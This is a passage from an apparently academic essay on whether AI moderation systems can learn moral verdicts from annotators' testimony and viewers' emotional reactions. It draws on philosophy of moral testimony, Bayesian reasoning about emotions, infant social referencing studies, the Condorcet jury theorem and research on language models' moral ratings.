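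In that case, the strength of their testimony depends on the margin. Suppose each annotator is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is correct, their errors are independent, and the moderator starts with no view either way. Each answer of "wrong" multiplies the odds that the mockery is wrong by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and each answer of "not wrong" divides them by 4. A nine-to-four split therefore gives odds of 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, while a seven-to-six split gives odds of only 4 to 1, the same as a single annotator's answer would give. A dataset that contains only majority labels doesn't distinguish these two cases.

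Agreement can also conceal a conflict. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, two detectives each tell you there was exactly one thief, but one has evidence that it was Steph and the other that it was Seth. You can reasonably believe there was one thief, even though their evidence conflicts. Likewise, five of the nine annotators might object to the man's humiliation and the other four to the friends' swearing. If the next clip shows friends swearing at a man who enjoys the joke, the nine will no longer agree, and the moderator could not have predicted this from the label "wrong".

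Annotators may not be giving evidence about right and wrong. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles they can play when developers use human judgements to train chatbots. They can extend the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge, provide evidence about some fact, or exercise authority as a representative sample of the public that helps decide how the system should behave.

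The four dissenters should be treated differently in each of these roles. If the annotators are standing in for the designers, the dissent is noise, and the designers can overrule anyone they disagree with. If the annotators are exercising authority, nine may outvote four as in a legislature, and the result can be legitimate without being correct. If they are providing evidence about what the community thinks, the developer should keep the whole split, because the aim is to estimate how opinion divides, including the 69% who object. Their answer amounts to testimony that the mockery is wrong only if they are giving evidence about the act itself.

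The instructions often indicate what role the developers intended annotators to play. In one of Coyne's examples, developers ask annotators which output best fits company policy, which suggests that the annotators are standing in for the designers. In another, developers ask whether most people would find an output offensive, to gather evidence about other people's views. A moderator who can see the instructions can check whether the developers asked annotators for their own moral judgement.

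### Verdicts without reasons

Even sincere and competent people can seem a poor source of moral beliefs. Fletcher (2016), in *Moral Testimony*, imagines a man who has tickets to a boxing match and meets a friend on the way. She tells him where the stadium is, and he heads there. She then tells him that it is morally wrong to watch boxing, and he goes back to his hotel. Giving up the match solely because she called it wrong is odd in a way that trusting her directions is not.

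Fletcher uses two distinctions to identify the cases that seem odd. The first concerns what the speaker says. Testimony has pure moral content if it states a moral claim without giving a ground for it, as in "stealing is wrong". It has impure content if it supplies a morally relevant fact, such as that caged animals feel pain, or cites such a fact as the ground for a moral claim. The second concerns how the hearer uses the testimony. Reliance is direct if the hearer bases a moral judgement only on the testimony, and indirect if the testimony is only part of the basis.

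A person can learn from pure testimony without relying on it directly. Suppose two people believe that eating fish is wrong if fish feel pain, and one of them is an expert on animal pain. When the expert says that eating fish is wrong, the other can infer that fish feel pain and then judge for herself whether eating them is wrong. This seems unobjectionable, because she has used a moral statement as evidence of a non-moral fact.

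Problems appear when the testimony is pure and the reliance is direct. In one of Fletcher's cases, someone hears "my cousin did something immoral" and judges that the cousin acted wrongly, knowing nothing else about what happened. In another, which he takes from the philosopher Sarah McGrath, a person knows all the relevant facts about the death penalty and has thought about it carefully without concluding that it is wrong. She then judges that it is wrong only because someone else says so.

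A dataset of bare verdicts closely resembles the death penalty case. An annotator reads a description of an act and gives a verdict without a reason, and training adjusts the model to match that verdict. The resemblance is weaker when annotators use words such as "rude" or "cruel", which both describe and condemn an act. Fletcher sets such words aside because it is disputed whether testimony that uses them is pure.

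Many bare verdicts can also reveal reasons that no one stated. If annotators condemn mocking a friend but accept mocking a friend who enjoys it, the contrast suggests that the friend's enjoyment matters. Delphi could in principle have learned many such contrasts from its training data, which combined actions with different contexts. But a model might only memorise the pattern of answers without picking up the reason.

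General text is different because it includes reasons. An advice columnist might write that a joke was cruel because the man had trusted his friends not to repeat his secret. This is impure testimony, and a model that has learned from it can connect the verdict with a reason. Such a model might even rely on bare labels indirectly, as the listener did with the remark about fish. A viewer's report of feeling pain for the man is also impure testimony, because it states a fact that may be morally relevant but makes no moral claim.

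### Why moral deference seems defective

Deference here means forming a belief on someone else's say-so. Robert Hopkins divides philosophers who are pessimistic about moral deference into those who think that testimony cannot supply moral knowledge and those who think that it can, but that people should not use it.

The most common explanation belongs to the second camp. According to Fletcher, Philip Nickel and Alison Hills argue that testimony can provide a correct moral belief without moral understanding. Someone with moral understanding grasps why an act is right or wrong well enough to judge similar cases for herself. Hills considers this understanding essential to good character and to doing the right thing for the right reasons. The man who gives up the boxing match on his friend's word may be doing the right thing, but he could not explain why it is right.

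Fletcher thinks this explanation is partly right but incomplete. It also seems odd to judge a painting beautiful solely because Ruth said so, although no one's moral character is at stake. Yet no one minds learning from Ruth what a Spanish word means. Fletcher thinks the difference arises because moral and aesthetic judgements are closely connected to feelings, which are hard to form from testimony alone. If you hear only that Colin is admirable, you may believe it, but you will not admire him until you learn more about him.

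This explanation works on several theories of moral judgement. If judging an act wrong consists partly in resenting it, a person who defers without feeling resentment has not fully made the judgement. If it consists in believing that resentment is fitting, she can make the judgement, but she then believes she should have a feeling she lacks.

Others defend moral deference. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills recounts Karen Jones's case of Peter, who is committed to avoiding sexism and racism but is not very good at recognising them. When other people tell him that certain men are sexist, he would seem foolish to insist on seeing it for himself. In *Reply to Wiland*, Jones (1999) describes this as moral testimony rather than advice about what to do. Wiland (1999) agrees that philosophers had neglected how much people's moral views depend on what others tell them, but is not convinced by Jones's main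 argument. Whether the testimony is pure is also debatable, since the word "sexist" gives Peter some idea of what the men did wrong.

In *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, Chamberlain (2024) argues that even philosophers, whose work demands a critical stance, should defer to marginalised people's moral testimony about their experiences of marginalisation. Jones and Schroeter (2014) warn that people who trust themselves too much and refuse to accept moral reasons second-hand make it harder for everyone to deliberate together.

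Paulina Sliwa denies that moral deference is a special problem. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, explains Sliwa's argument alongside a similar one by Daniel Groll and Jason Decker. Something is wrong with a person who believes only on testimony that burning cats for fun is wrong, but the same is equally true of a person who believes only on testimony that 2 + 2 = 4. In both cases the problem is ignorance of something obvious, and the deference itself is harmless.

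Fileva replies that people also object to moral deference on hard questions. You can let a friend work out the tip merely because it is convenient, but convenience is a bad reason to let her decide for you whether a war is just. Fileva accepts that deference is sometimes right, for instance when the stakes are high and someone else is more likely to answer correctly, but thinks it always needs a justification.

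She also rejects the standard explanations for this. People often rely on moral intuitions they cannot explain, and few philosophers object, so a lack of understanding cannot be the whole problem. A lack of feeling cannot be the whole problem either, since someone can properly judge a distant calamity to be terrible without being distraught about it. These examples are good evidence about ordinary practice but weaker evidence against Hills, who could regard unexplained intuitions as second best too.

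Fileva's own explanation is that, in Western societies at least, people expect every capable adult to help work out what is right, much as they expect citizens to take part in politics. She argues that a community is more likely to find the moral truth if everyone contributes their own moral judgment, because even the wisest person will miss something.

### Which defects carry over to a machine

The complaint about character does not apply to the system, because a moderator does not need it to be virtuous or to deserve credit for its verdicts. The duty to take part in moral reasoning does not obviously apply to it either. Fileva exempts people with serious cognitive impairments from this duty, and suggests that the emotional deficits of psychopathy probably exempt people too.

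The moderator does have that duty. If a company gives thousands of moderators the same system and they all defer to it, they will all repeat its errors, whereas their own judgements would have been partly independent. The harm would come from how people used the system, even if its individual verdicts were better than most moderators' verdicts.

A lack of moral understanding is also a practical weakness. Besides misjudging the clip in which the man enjoys the teasing, the system may repeat a mistaken verdict, such as one based on an annotator's false belief that the man had not agreed to the joke. Someone who understood why the annotator objected could see, on learning that he had agreed, that the objection did not apply.

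The mismatch that Fletcher describes cannot arise in a system without feelings, because the system has no resentment that could fail to match its beliefs. But testimony rarely changes people's feelings by itself, so someone surrounded by people who call cruelty harmless may still recoil from it. A system without feelings would lack this safeguard when learning from their verdicts. Feelings that are slow to change can also preserve prejudice, as when a person's disgust persists after she has heard good reasons to abandon it.

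A more basic difficulty is that, if moral judgements consist partly of feelings, a system without feelings cannot judge that the mockery is wrong, no matter who tells it so. It could still pass on people's judgements, and the go-between version of the account requires only that.

### Does testimony require empathy?

According to Kauppinen (2017), in *Empathy as the Moral Sense?*, the philosopher Michael Slote holds that empathy is essential to the transmission of knowledge by testimony. This fits Slote's wider view that beliefs are partly emotional states, which a review of *A Sentimentalist Theory of the Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses critically. If taking on someone's belief means taking on a partly emotional state, a system without feelings could not learn anything from testimony.

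Learning from testimony does not seem to require sharing the speaker's state of mind. People learn train times from printed timetables without sharing anyone's state of mind, and they sometimes learn about values in the same way. *How Empathy Inhibits Trust* notes that people can defer to others on evaluative matters without trying to adopt their perspective.

Empathy can still help people decide whom to believe. Zaborowski (2016), in *A Short Comment on Michael Slote, "The Many Faces of Empathy"*, points out that a speaker's tone and expression can reveal that she is joking or insincere, and thinks that more empathetic listeners probably read these signs better. A model that receives only labels has no access to them. Bailey (2018), in *Empathy and Testimonial Trust*, argues that empathy can build trust in members of oppressed groups, but that relying on it can also distort whom people trust.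 Empathy therefore seems to help people judge testimony, though imperfectly, and it doesn't seem necessary for learning from testimony.

In one of Slote's examples, a child picks up her parents' fear of snakes and so learns that snakes are dangerous, although her parents may never have said so. Zaborowski objects that this is emotional contagion, not empathy, and that a child can pick up a parent's fear of flying in the same way. A system trained on reaction data resembles this child because it learns from people's reactions rather than their testimony, but it does not feel the fear.

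Kauppinen argues against the claim that empathy is the sense through which people perceive moral qualities, which is related to the claim about testimony but separate from it. Slote thinks moral approval is a warm feeling that people catch from a warm-hearted person. Kauppinen imagines a cold shopkeeper, Joachim, who is honest purely out of duty, and a man named Immanuel who approves of him. Slote's view implies that Immanuel can't feel this approval, since Joachim has no warmth for him to catch, but it seems perfectly possible that he could.

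Kauppinen concludes that someone without empathy can still approve or disapprove morally, but this gives only limited support to the idea that the system can. He thinks moral approval and disapproval involve dispositions to praise and blame, which show up in emotions such as admiration and anger. A person can lack empathy and still have those emotions, but a system without feelings would not have them.

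### How far testimony can reach

Suppose the annotators are sincere, competent and independent, and the system passes on what they said without distortion. The moderator can then rely on their verdicts and apply them to clear cases. If they said that humiliating a friend is wrong, she has good grounds to condemn a clip that plainly shows someone doing so. But the annotators did not tell her that this clip is such a case. She must rely on the system's classification or watch the clip herself to know that.

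When annotators disagree, a system that sides with the minority can still rely on some people's testimony, but it needs a reason to trust them over the majority. Peter might have such a reason if the people he trusts have often noticed sexism that he missed and later came to see. A system would need comparable evidence, beyond the dissenters' own verdicts, that the four dissenters, for example, were better judges of mockery than the other nine annotators.

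Testimony does not support a verdict that every source rejected. Erich Jones (2025) argues in *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?* that philosophers should take seriously the idea that all justification for moral beliefs ultimately comes from testimony. Even if that is right, a system could justify the rejected verdict only by reasoning from testimony about other matters, and the moderator would have to examine that reasoning.

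In the original case, none of the thirteen viewers called the mockery wrong. If the system had only their reactions, no one told it that the friends were doing wrong, so its verdict needs another basis, such as an inference from the pain that three viewers felt.

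## Testing whether the system infers value from feelings

People start using other people's feelings as evidence in infancy. Sorce and colleagues (1985), in *Maternal Emotional Signaling*, tested one-year-olds on a "visual cliff", a sheet of safety glass over what looks like a 30-centimetre drop. Each infant's mother stood on the far side and held a fixed expression. When the mothers looked happy, 74% of the infants crawled across, but none of the 17 infants whose mothers looked afraid did so.

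The obvious explanation is that the infants inferred from their mothers' fear that the drop was dangerous. On the last account of derivative access, an AI system would reason in the same way, inferring from the three viewers' pain that the friends were doing something wrong.

But the infants may not have been reasoning in this way. Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph (2016), in *Decisions at the Brink*, point out that 11 of the 17 infants who saw a fearful face went over the edge before turning back, so they would have fallen without the glass. Most infants did not look at their mothers before setting out, and 40% dropped out of the experiment. Infants may also look to a parent for comfort. If so, a frightened face might just upset them. According to *Determining the Function of Social Referencing*, infants look more often when a cliff is steeper, even though a steep cliff leaves less doubt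 about the danger.

Other results fit inference better. Walle and colleagues note that about a third of the infants crossed when their mothers looked sad, but very few did when their mothers looked afraid or angry, so the infants were not just avoiding unpleasant faces. Later studies comparing negative emotions have had mixed results. Infants also seem to weigh a parent's reaction against what they can see. When researchers reduced the drop to a few centimetres, nearly 75% of infants did not look to their caregiver, and those who looked and saw fear crossed anyway, according to I-LABS's *Visual Cliff Experiment*.

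Karasik and colleagues replaced the glass with a real drop of adjustable height, and an experimenter stood ready to catch infants who fell. Infants with months of practice at crawling or walking followed their mothers' advice mainly when they could not tell whether the drop was safe. Infants who had just learned to walk used the advice inconsistently and often walked over the edge. In earlier research, 18-month-olds began to follow advice on gentle slopes when they wore slippery shoes.

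An infant who treats her mother's fear as a sign of danger assumes that her mother is usually afraid of things that really are dangerous. She can learn from her own falls whether this is true. A system that treats people's anger or pain as a sign of wrongdoing needs a similar assumption, but it has no comparable experience to test it against.

### From an emotion back to its cause

Adults draw more detailed conclusions from emotions. Saxe and Houlihan (2017), in *Formalizing emotion concepts within a Bayesian model of theory of mind*, propose that people rely on an intuitive theory of how other minds work. According to this theory, an emotion results from how someone interprets an event in light of her goals, beliefs and values. An observer can reason forwards, from an event to the emotion someone will feel about it, or backwards, from an emotion to the beliefs and desires that would explain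 it.

Saxe and Houlihan describe an experiment in which participants read that Grace put white powder in another girl's coffee. The powder was poison, and the girl died. Participants who saw Grace smile afterwards inferred that she had known it was poison and had wanted the girl to die. *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* gives the formula for such reasoning:

P(b, d | e, o) ∝ P(e | b, d, o) × P(b, d)

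Here b and d are the person's beliefs and desires, e is her emotion and o is the outcome. The left side is how probable those beliefs and desires are, given her emotion and the outcome. It is proportional to how likely she would be to feel that emotion if she held them, multiplied by how probable they were before anyone saw her reaction. A smile would be very surprising if Grace had thought the powder was sugar, so her smile is strong evidence that she didn't.

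People can also infer events they did not see from other people's expressions. Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *Emotion as Information in Early Social Learning*, argue that even infants and young children do this. Infants aged 12 to 18 months usually look longer at an improbable outcome than at a probable one. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, this difference shrank or reversed after another person looked surprised, which suggests that the infants had changed their expectations. Houlihan, Ong and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning about the antecedents of emotions*, modelled how adults work out which event caused an expression. Their model compares the emotions suggested by the expression with the emotions people would expect in various situations. It closely matched people's judgements without being fitted to them.

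A facial expression may provide little of the information on its own. According to Saxe and Houlihan, people can find the same intense face equally plausible as a response to a child's return from military service or to a terrorist attack. Observers also need to know about the situation. A system trained only on recordings of faces would therefore have a weak basis for any inference, and would do better if it also had the clips people were watching.

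But even a perfect inference of this kind reveals only the person's own appraisal. If a viewer is angry at a gay couple for holding hands, an observer can correctly infer that the couple's behaviour conflicts with the viewer's values, but this doesn't show that the couple is doing anything wrong. Saxe and Houlihan note that people tend to assume that others share their values, which may make this distinction easy to overlook. Someone who shares the viewer's values will take her anger as a reason to think the behaviour wrong, without noticing that this depends on those values being sound.

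### The missing moral premise

An inference from anger to wrongness has to include that step. Written out in full, it runs as follows:

1. People feel anger at this act.
2. Anger of this kind is usually fitting.
3. So the act is probably wrong.

Reaction data can show that people feel anger, but not that the anger is usually fitting. Anger at an act for being wrong is fitting only if the act is wrong, so to know how often such anger is fitting, someone must already know whether many acts are wrong.

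A developer might try to fill the gap by asking viewers whether their reactions were appropriate. The answers would be hard to use because an emotion can be fitting and still be wrong or unwise to feel, as with envy of a colleague's promotion. D'Arms and Jacobson use the term "moralistic fallacy" for inferring that an emotion is unfitting because it would be wrong to feel it. *The good fit* (Yao 2023) discusses their example of a racist joke, which may be funny even if it is wrong to be amused by it. Anger can also be useful without being fitting, for instance if it deters bullies but is aimed at someone who has done nothing wrong.

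A viewer who says her amusement at the mockery was inappropriate might mean that nothing funny happened, that laughing was unkind, or that laughing encourages the friends. The developer could ask a more precise question, such as "Was your anger fitting?" But a viewer can answer that only by deciding whether the friends did wrong, so the developer would be collecting verdict data.

Yao thinks that D'Arms and Jacobson separate fittingness from morality too sharply. On a view inspired by Aristotle, feeling accurately is a moral achievement, because people come to feel the right things only by caring about the right things. Yao concludes that no one can work out from a morally neutral position when emotions are fitting. If Yao is right, a developer will need moral judgement to assess amusement and grief as well as anger.

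Someone might still try to derive the premise from facts about human psychology. According to Olson's (2023) review, D'Arms and Jacobson's *Rational Sentimentalism* defends the claim that anger is sometimes fitting by arguing that people have a "deep and wide" concern with what others do and why. A concern is deep if removing it would be impossible or require great sacrifice, and wide if it shows up in many commitments and tendencies. Large amounts of reaction data from many societies could be good evidence of both.

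Olson objects that xenophobia also seems to be a deep and widespread human tendency, yet it does not make hostility to strangers fitting. D'Arms and Jacobson accept that critical reflection undermines some human tendencies, and xenophobia may be one of them, but Olson asks why reflection could not undermine anger too. Whoever is right, a record of reactions does not include that reflection. *The alchemists* (2025) raises a related doubt about whether D'Arms and Jacobson can base values on facts about human sentiments while also treating those values as fundamental. Even if their defence works, it shows only that anger is sometimes fitting, whereas the inference from anger to value requires that anger is usually fitting in cases like the one at hand.

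A fitting emotion may also not be enough to show that the act is wrong. D'Arms and Jacobson use the myth of Agamemnon, who sacrificed his daughter so that his fleet could succeed at Troy. They think his guilt was fitting because he betrayed her, even if he did what he morally ought to have done. Olson replies that betraying her was wrong in one respect, even if the sacrifice was right overall. On either view, someone who knew only that Agamemnon's guilt was fitting could not conclude that he should have spared her.

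Berker (2025), in *What Is Rational Sentimentalism?*, challenges the claim that no one can say when fear, pride or amusement is fitting without referring to people's responses. Fear, for example, might be fitting when its object is likely to cause harm. A developer with a similar account of moral anger could check each angry reaction against it. But that account would be a theory of which acts are wrong, so the developer could apply it directly to the clip without asking how anyone felt.

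### How much a feeling should change the verdict

A feeling can be useful evidence without being conclusive, and probability theory provides a way to calculate how useful. Suppose that 30% of the acts in some collection are wrong. This is the prior, the probability that an act is wrong before anyone looks at the reactions to it. Suppose also that people report disgust at 80% of the wrong acts and 40% of the permissible ones. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that an act is wrong if people report disgust at it:

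P(wrong | disgust) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 0.46

Out of 1,000 acts, 300 would be wrong. Of those, 240 would disgust people, as would 280 of the 700 permissible acts. So 240 of the 520 acts that disgust people, or 46%, would be wrong. An act that disgusts people is therefore more likely than average to be wrong, but it is still more likely to be permissible than wrong. If no one reports disgust, the probability that the act is wrong falls to about 13%.

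The answer depends heavily on the prior. If only 10% of the acts were wrong, disgust would raise the probability that an act is wrong to 0.18. If half were wrong, it would raise it to 0.67. The ratio between the two rates also matters, but their absolute size does not, so rates of 8% and 4% would support the same conclusion as 80% and 40%.

This calculation requires only that disgust be more common in response to wrong acts than to permissible ones. The disgust doesn't have to be fitting. Disgust at meat full of maggots is fitting, although nothing morally wrong has happened, and disgust at a cruel act might be evidence of wrongness even if "disgusting" is the wrong word for the act.

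The inference can therefore use the viewers' pain in the mockery case, even though none of them was indignant. Suppose that at least three of thirteen viewers feel pain on someone's behalf in response to 30% of clips that show wrongdoing and 5% of clips that don't, such as a clip of a visit to the dentist. If the prior probability of wrongdoing is 0.3, their pain raises it to 0.72. The other ten viewers' amusement would lower that probability only if such amusement were less common in response to wrongdoing than to harmless fun, and many people laugh at both.

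### Where the rates could come from

A developer has to sort acts into wrong and permissible before calculating rates such as 80% and 40%, and someone with different moral views would sort them differently. Suppose that 100 of the 280 permissible acts that disgust people are displays of affection by gay couples, and that a second developer considers these wrong. She counts 400 wrong acts, of which 340 (85%) disgust people, and 600 permissible acts, of which 180 (30%) do. On her figures, an act that disgusts people is 65% likely to be wrong, rather than 46%. Both developers have the same reports of disgust, and those reports give no reason to prefer either set of figures.

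The developers could use only cases on which nearly everyone agrees, such as torturing someone for fun and tying one's shoelaces, but they would then have to assume that the rates also hold in disputed cases. That is doubtful, because disgust might distinguish torture from tying shoelaces almost perfectly and still be useless for deciding whether a joke has gone too far.

Another option is to estimate the rates without sorting the acts. Statisticians can sometimes estimate the accuracy of several medical tests without knowing which patients are ill, by studying how often the tests agree. This works if the tests err independently, so that a shared cause such as the illness explains their agreement. A developer could treat anger, disgust and pain as three tests for wrongness. But the shared cause of these reactions might be that an act breaks a local custom or is unpleasant to watch. The statistics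 would not show whether the shared cause was wrongness, so the developer would have to decide.

A defender of the system could reply that people face the same circle. No one has checked human moral beliefs against a list of moral facts obtained in some other way. Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, discusses a well-known version of this worry. Evolution shaped people's evaluative attitudes, and sceptics see no reason to expect that it made those attitudes track value that exists independently of them. Vavova responds that the sceptics cannot show that people's moral beliefs are unreliable without assuming something about what is right and wrong. One objection is that this response would prevent people from ever revising their moral beliefs, even after learning that something had damaged their capacity for moral judgement as a whole.

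The defender's reply is partly right. If people may use some moral beliefs to test others, it would be unfair to expect a system to justify its premise about anger without relying on any moral beliefs. A person can start with the belief that bullying is wrong, notice that bullying usually makes her angry, and give her anger some weight in less obvious cases. A language model trained on general text could start in a similar way.

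But this reply does not help a system that has only reaction data, because such a system has no moral beliefs. People may also be able to avoid the circle in a way the system cannot. If Tappolet is right, a person's own indignation gives her some justification for believing that an act is wrong, and she needs no premise about how reliable indignation is. A system that infers wrongness from a record of someone else's indignation does need that premise. The defender's reply therefore supports giving the system some moral beliefs to start from, but its verdicts would then depend on those beliefs, so the moderator should find out what they are.

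### How emotional words affect models' verdicts

Existing language models seem to use emotions as evidence in moral judgements, although they often do so crudely. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) shifted models' moral ratings by adding one emotion to each of a set of first-person accounts of actions. For example, someone who buys a puppy from a breeder instead of a shelter does so "feeling joy" in one version and "feeling remorse" in another. The researchers used six positive and six negative emotions and did not explain why the narrator felt them.

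One test used 1,008 claims about what people deserve, arranged in groups of four. In one group, the narrator feels justified in expecting her boyfriend to take her to dinner. This is reasonable if it is their anniversary or her birthday, and unreasonable if his brother has just died or she has cheated on him. The researchers added the same emotion to all four versions. They counted a "flip" when the emotion reversed the order of the average ratings, for instance when the unreasonable claims were rated more acceptable than the reasonable ones.

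The often-quoted figure of 20% is the share of groups of claims, not single verdicts, that flipped in the worst case, which was a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with negative emotions. In GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest models in the study, only 3% to 4% of groups flipped. Smaller effects were much more common. Even in these two models, an added emotion narrowed the gap between reasonable and unreasonable claims in 18% to 58% of groups.

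A flip is hard to defend as good reasoning, since there is no obvious reason why the same sadness should make expecting dinner more reasonable after cheating than on an anniversary. But some of the smaller changes could be sensible. One template began with "out of", as in "out of anger", which gives the narrator a motive, and motives can affect whether an act is wrong. Remorse raised the models' ratings, but it also raised those of all four people who judged a sample of the cases.

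The comparison with people is weak for other reasons too. The four raters judged only 100 situations, from a different dataset, so there is no human flip rate to compare with the models' rates. Their ratings rose by an average of 0.20 points with positive emotions and 0.25 with negative ones, but individual raters varied a lot. The models were also instructed to consider how much the added emotions changed an act's acceptability, which may have made them more likely to report a change.

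More importantly for the moderator, Saim and Jiang added the feelings of the person who acted, not those of onlookers, which are what reaction data record. A follow-up experiment could describe the mockery and add that three people watching it looked pained. A second version could also say that the three had just eaten bad oysters. A good reasoner would give their pained looks some weight in the first version and almost none in the second, where the oysters explain them. A model that condemned the friends equally in both would be reacting to the word "pained".

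### Who makes the inference

A reaction predictor reasons, if it reasons at all, from a clip to the feelings people will have about it. An inference about value starts from those feelings and reaches a judgment about what the clip shows. If the system outputs only "amusement 77%, empathic pain 23%", any inference that the mockery is wrong comes from someone else, perhaps the moderator or the developer who wrote a rule for deriving verdicts from feelings.

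Researchers can build inference into a system. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* describes models that simulate how a person with certain beliefs and preferences would act, then use Bayes' theorem to infer the beliefs and preferences behind an observed action. Anyone can inspect the assumptions in such a model, whereas a neural network trained to produce verdicts has no explicit list of them. If its developers train it on the 1,000 acts above, with people's reports of disgust as its input and the first developer's labels as the correct answers, it will learn to output about 0.46 for disgust. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer, but the network could have reached it by memorising a frequency.

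The network may be inferring even if it cannot state its premises. Saxe and Houlihan point out that people's own intuitive theories are generally not explicit or open to introspection, and an infant at the edge of a drop could not state a premise either. A better test is to change one premise and see whether the conclusion changes as it should. If the moderator tells the system that only 10% of the acts in a new collection are wrong, a system that combines a prior with evidence should lower its answer from 0.46 to 0.18, whereas a network that had memorised the frequency would still output 0.46. The oyster example tests the same ability in another way.

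If a system passed such tests, it would be reasonable to say that it was inferring value from feelings. Its premise about how feelings relate to wrongness would still have come from labelled verdicts, general text or its developers, so the moderator would have to assess that premise just as she would if she had made the inference herself.

She also needs to know who made the inference so that she does not count the same evidence twice. Suppose the system has already used the three viewers' pain to raise the probability of wrongdoing from 0.3 to 0.72. If the moderator then adjusts for their pain again, at the same rates, she will arrive at 0.94 without learning anything new.

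## Finding out why a verdict departs from human reactions

Even if the viewers' pain supports the verdict on the mockery, it does not explain why the system reached a verdict that most of their reactions did not suggest. The system might have corrected for people's mistakes. It might also have misread the clip, responded to the wording of the question, or followed a rule that its developers added later. A moderator can often tell these causes apart, because changing the question, the clip or the training would have different effects depending on the cause.

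### What the verdict departs from

A verdict can depart from one person's reaction, from the majority's, or from what people would feel if they were informed and calm. When viewers split ten to three, every verdict departs from somebody's reaction, so a verdict that departs from a single viewer's reaction needs little explanation. One that departs from the majority's reaction needs more, at least if the ten viewers' amusement amounted to approval.

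Nobody recorded how informed and calm people would react to the clip, but a developer could estimate it by playing the soundtrack to new viewers, telling them how the friends usually treat the man, and asking for their reactions the next day. If the viewers learn that he had begged his friends to stop, and most of them no longer find the clip funny, the system's verdict would depart from the recorded majority but agree with better-informed people. If they learn instead that he wrote the jokes himself for his birthday party, the verdict would probably depart from both the recorded majority and the better-informed people.

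This difference matters most on a response-dependent view of value, on which the reactions of informed, calm people determine what is wrong. On that view, a verdict that departs from those reactions is mistaken by definition. However, someone who waits until she is calm may stop noticing what made her angry.

The system may have been wrong about how people would react. To check this, the moderator can ask it for a forecast of viewers' reactions as well as its own verdict. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared ways of getting such forecasts, testing them on 144 moral scenarios that 727 Americans had rated and on survey answers about family life from 32 countries. Asking a model what share of people would choose each answer, or how widely their answers would vary, reproduced the spread of human opinion better than asking it the same question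 many times. The models were poor at estimating their own errors, so asking the system how confident it is would help less.

If the system forecasts "amusement 77%, empathic pain 23%" and still calls the mockery wrong, its verdict really does depart from viewers' reactions, and the moderator has to explain why. If it instead forecasts that nearly everyone will feel pain, it has misjudged the viewers, and its verdict may follow from that mistake.

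### Averaging over many people

Averaging can make a system more accurate than the people it learned from, even if it has no moral insight. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic result in 1785, now known as the jury theorem. Suppose thirteen people judge whether an act is wrong, each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is:

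P = Σ C(13, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(13 − k), summed from k = 7 to k = 13

Here k is the number of people who are right, and C(13, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of thirteen. If each person is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 77% of the time. With 101 people, this rises to about 98%. But if each person is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 23% of the time with thirteen people and about 2% with 101.

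On cases affected by a shared prejudice, a majority vote can be less accurate than one person's judgment. Suppose people are right 70% of the time on four-fifths of clips, but only 20% of the time on the remaining fifth, which show a group they have learned to dislike. Each person is right 60% of the time overall. A majority vote of thirteen such people is right 94% of the time on the ordinary clips, but less than 1% of the time on clips of the disliked group. Adding more people with the same prejudice makes the vote on those clips even less accurate.

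Averaging normally moves a verdict towards the majority, so it cannot easily explain why a system would side with three viewers against ten unless that small sample happened to be unrepresentative. If 60% of all potential viewers would feel pain at the mockery, a random thirteen would include three or fewer such people about 0.8% of the time. That is unlikely for any one clip, but it could happen many times in a dataset of 61,046 clips. A system that had learned from thousands of similar clips might then come closer to the wider public's reaction than the thirteen viewers did. The developer could check by showing the clip to several hundred more people. If most of them felt pain, the original thirteen were unrepresentative.

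### When a model outperforms the people it imitates

Chess offers a test of these ideas, because players have ratings and games have winners. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models on records of online games between players below a certain rating. The training data included the moves and result of each game but not the players' ratings, the board or the rules. The researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against a chess program.

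The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but only at a low "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses among possible outputs. At a temperature of 1, a model picks each move with the probability it has estimated for that move, so it also reproduces people's blunders. Near 0, it almost always picks the most probable move, which works like a majority vote among the players. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if every player is equally likely to have supplied any given example, a model that reproduces the average of its sources cannot beat the best of them, so a low temperature is necessary in their setting.

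The players' errors must also be scattered. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then blunder at a crucial moment, but different players blunder in different ways, so the good move is still the most common choice. In line with this, lowering the temperature raised one model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

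The training data must also be diverse. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did no better than those players, whose moves in common positions varied less than weaker players' moves did. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 does not play like one rated 2000 who makes random mistakes.

If moral errors resemble chess blunders, a system trained on the verdicts of tired and hurried annotators could judge better than any of them. But a low temperature would make a shared prejudice worse. Suppose 60% of annotators condemn a gay couple for holding hands. A model that matches these annotators will condemn the couple in 60% of its answers at a temperature of 1, and in nearly all of its answers at a temperature near 0. Zhang and colleagues also point out that removing errors is not the same as finding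 solutions that no human expert could devise. Error removal would not explain a moral verdict that none of the system's sources had reached.

Others doubt that averages have any authority in ethics. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, criticise Delphi, the system that Jiang and colleagues trained on people's moral verdicts. They contrast it with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. Anyone could check that average by weighing the ox, but moral verdicts have no comparable check. They add that in some parts of Europe most people hold prejudices against Roma, so a model that averaged their judgements could reproduce those prejudices.

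One can accept this objection and still believe in moral truth. The example of the Roma is persuasive because readers think the majority is wrong. Talat and colleagues also object that moral views improve through debate and dissent, which a record of current opinion cannot replace. This second objection is weaker against a system that disagrees with the majority, although people still need some way to challenge the system's reasons.

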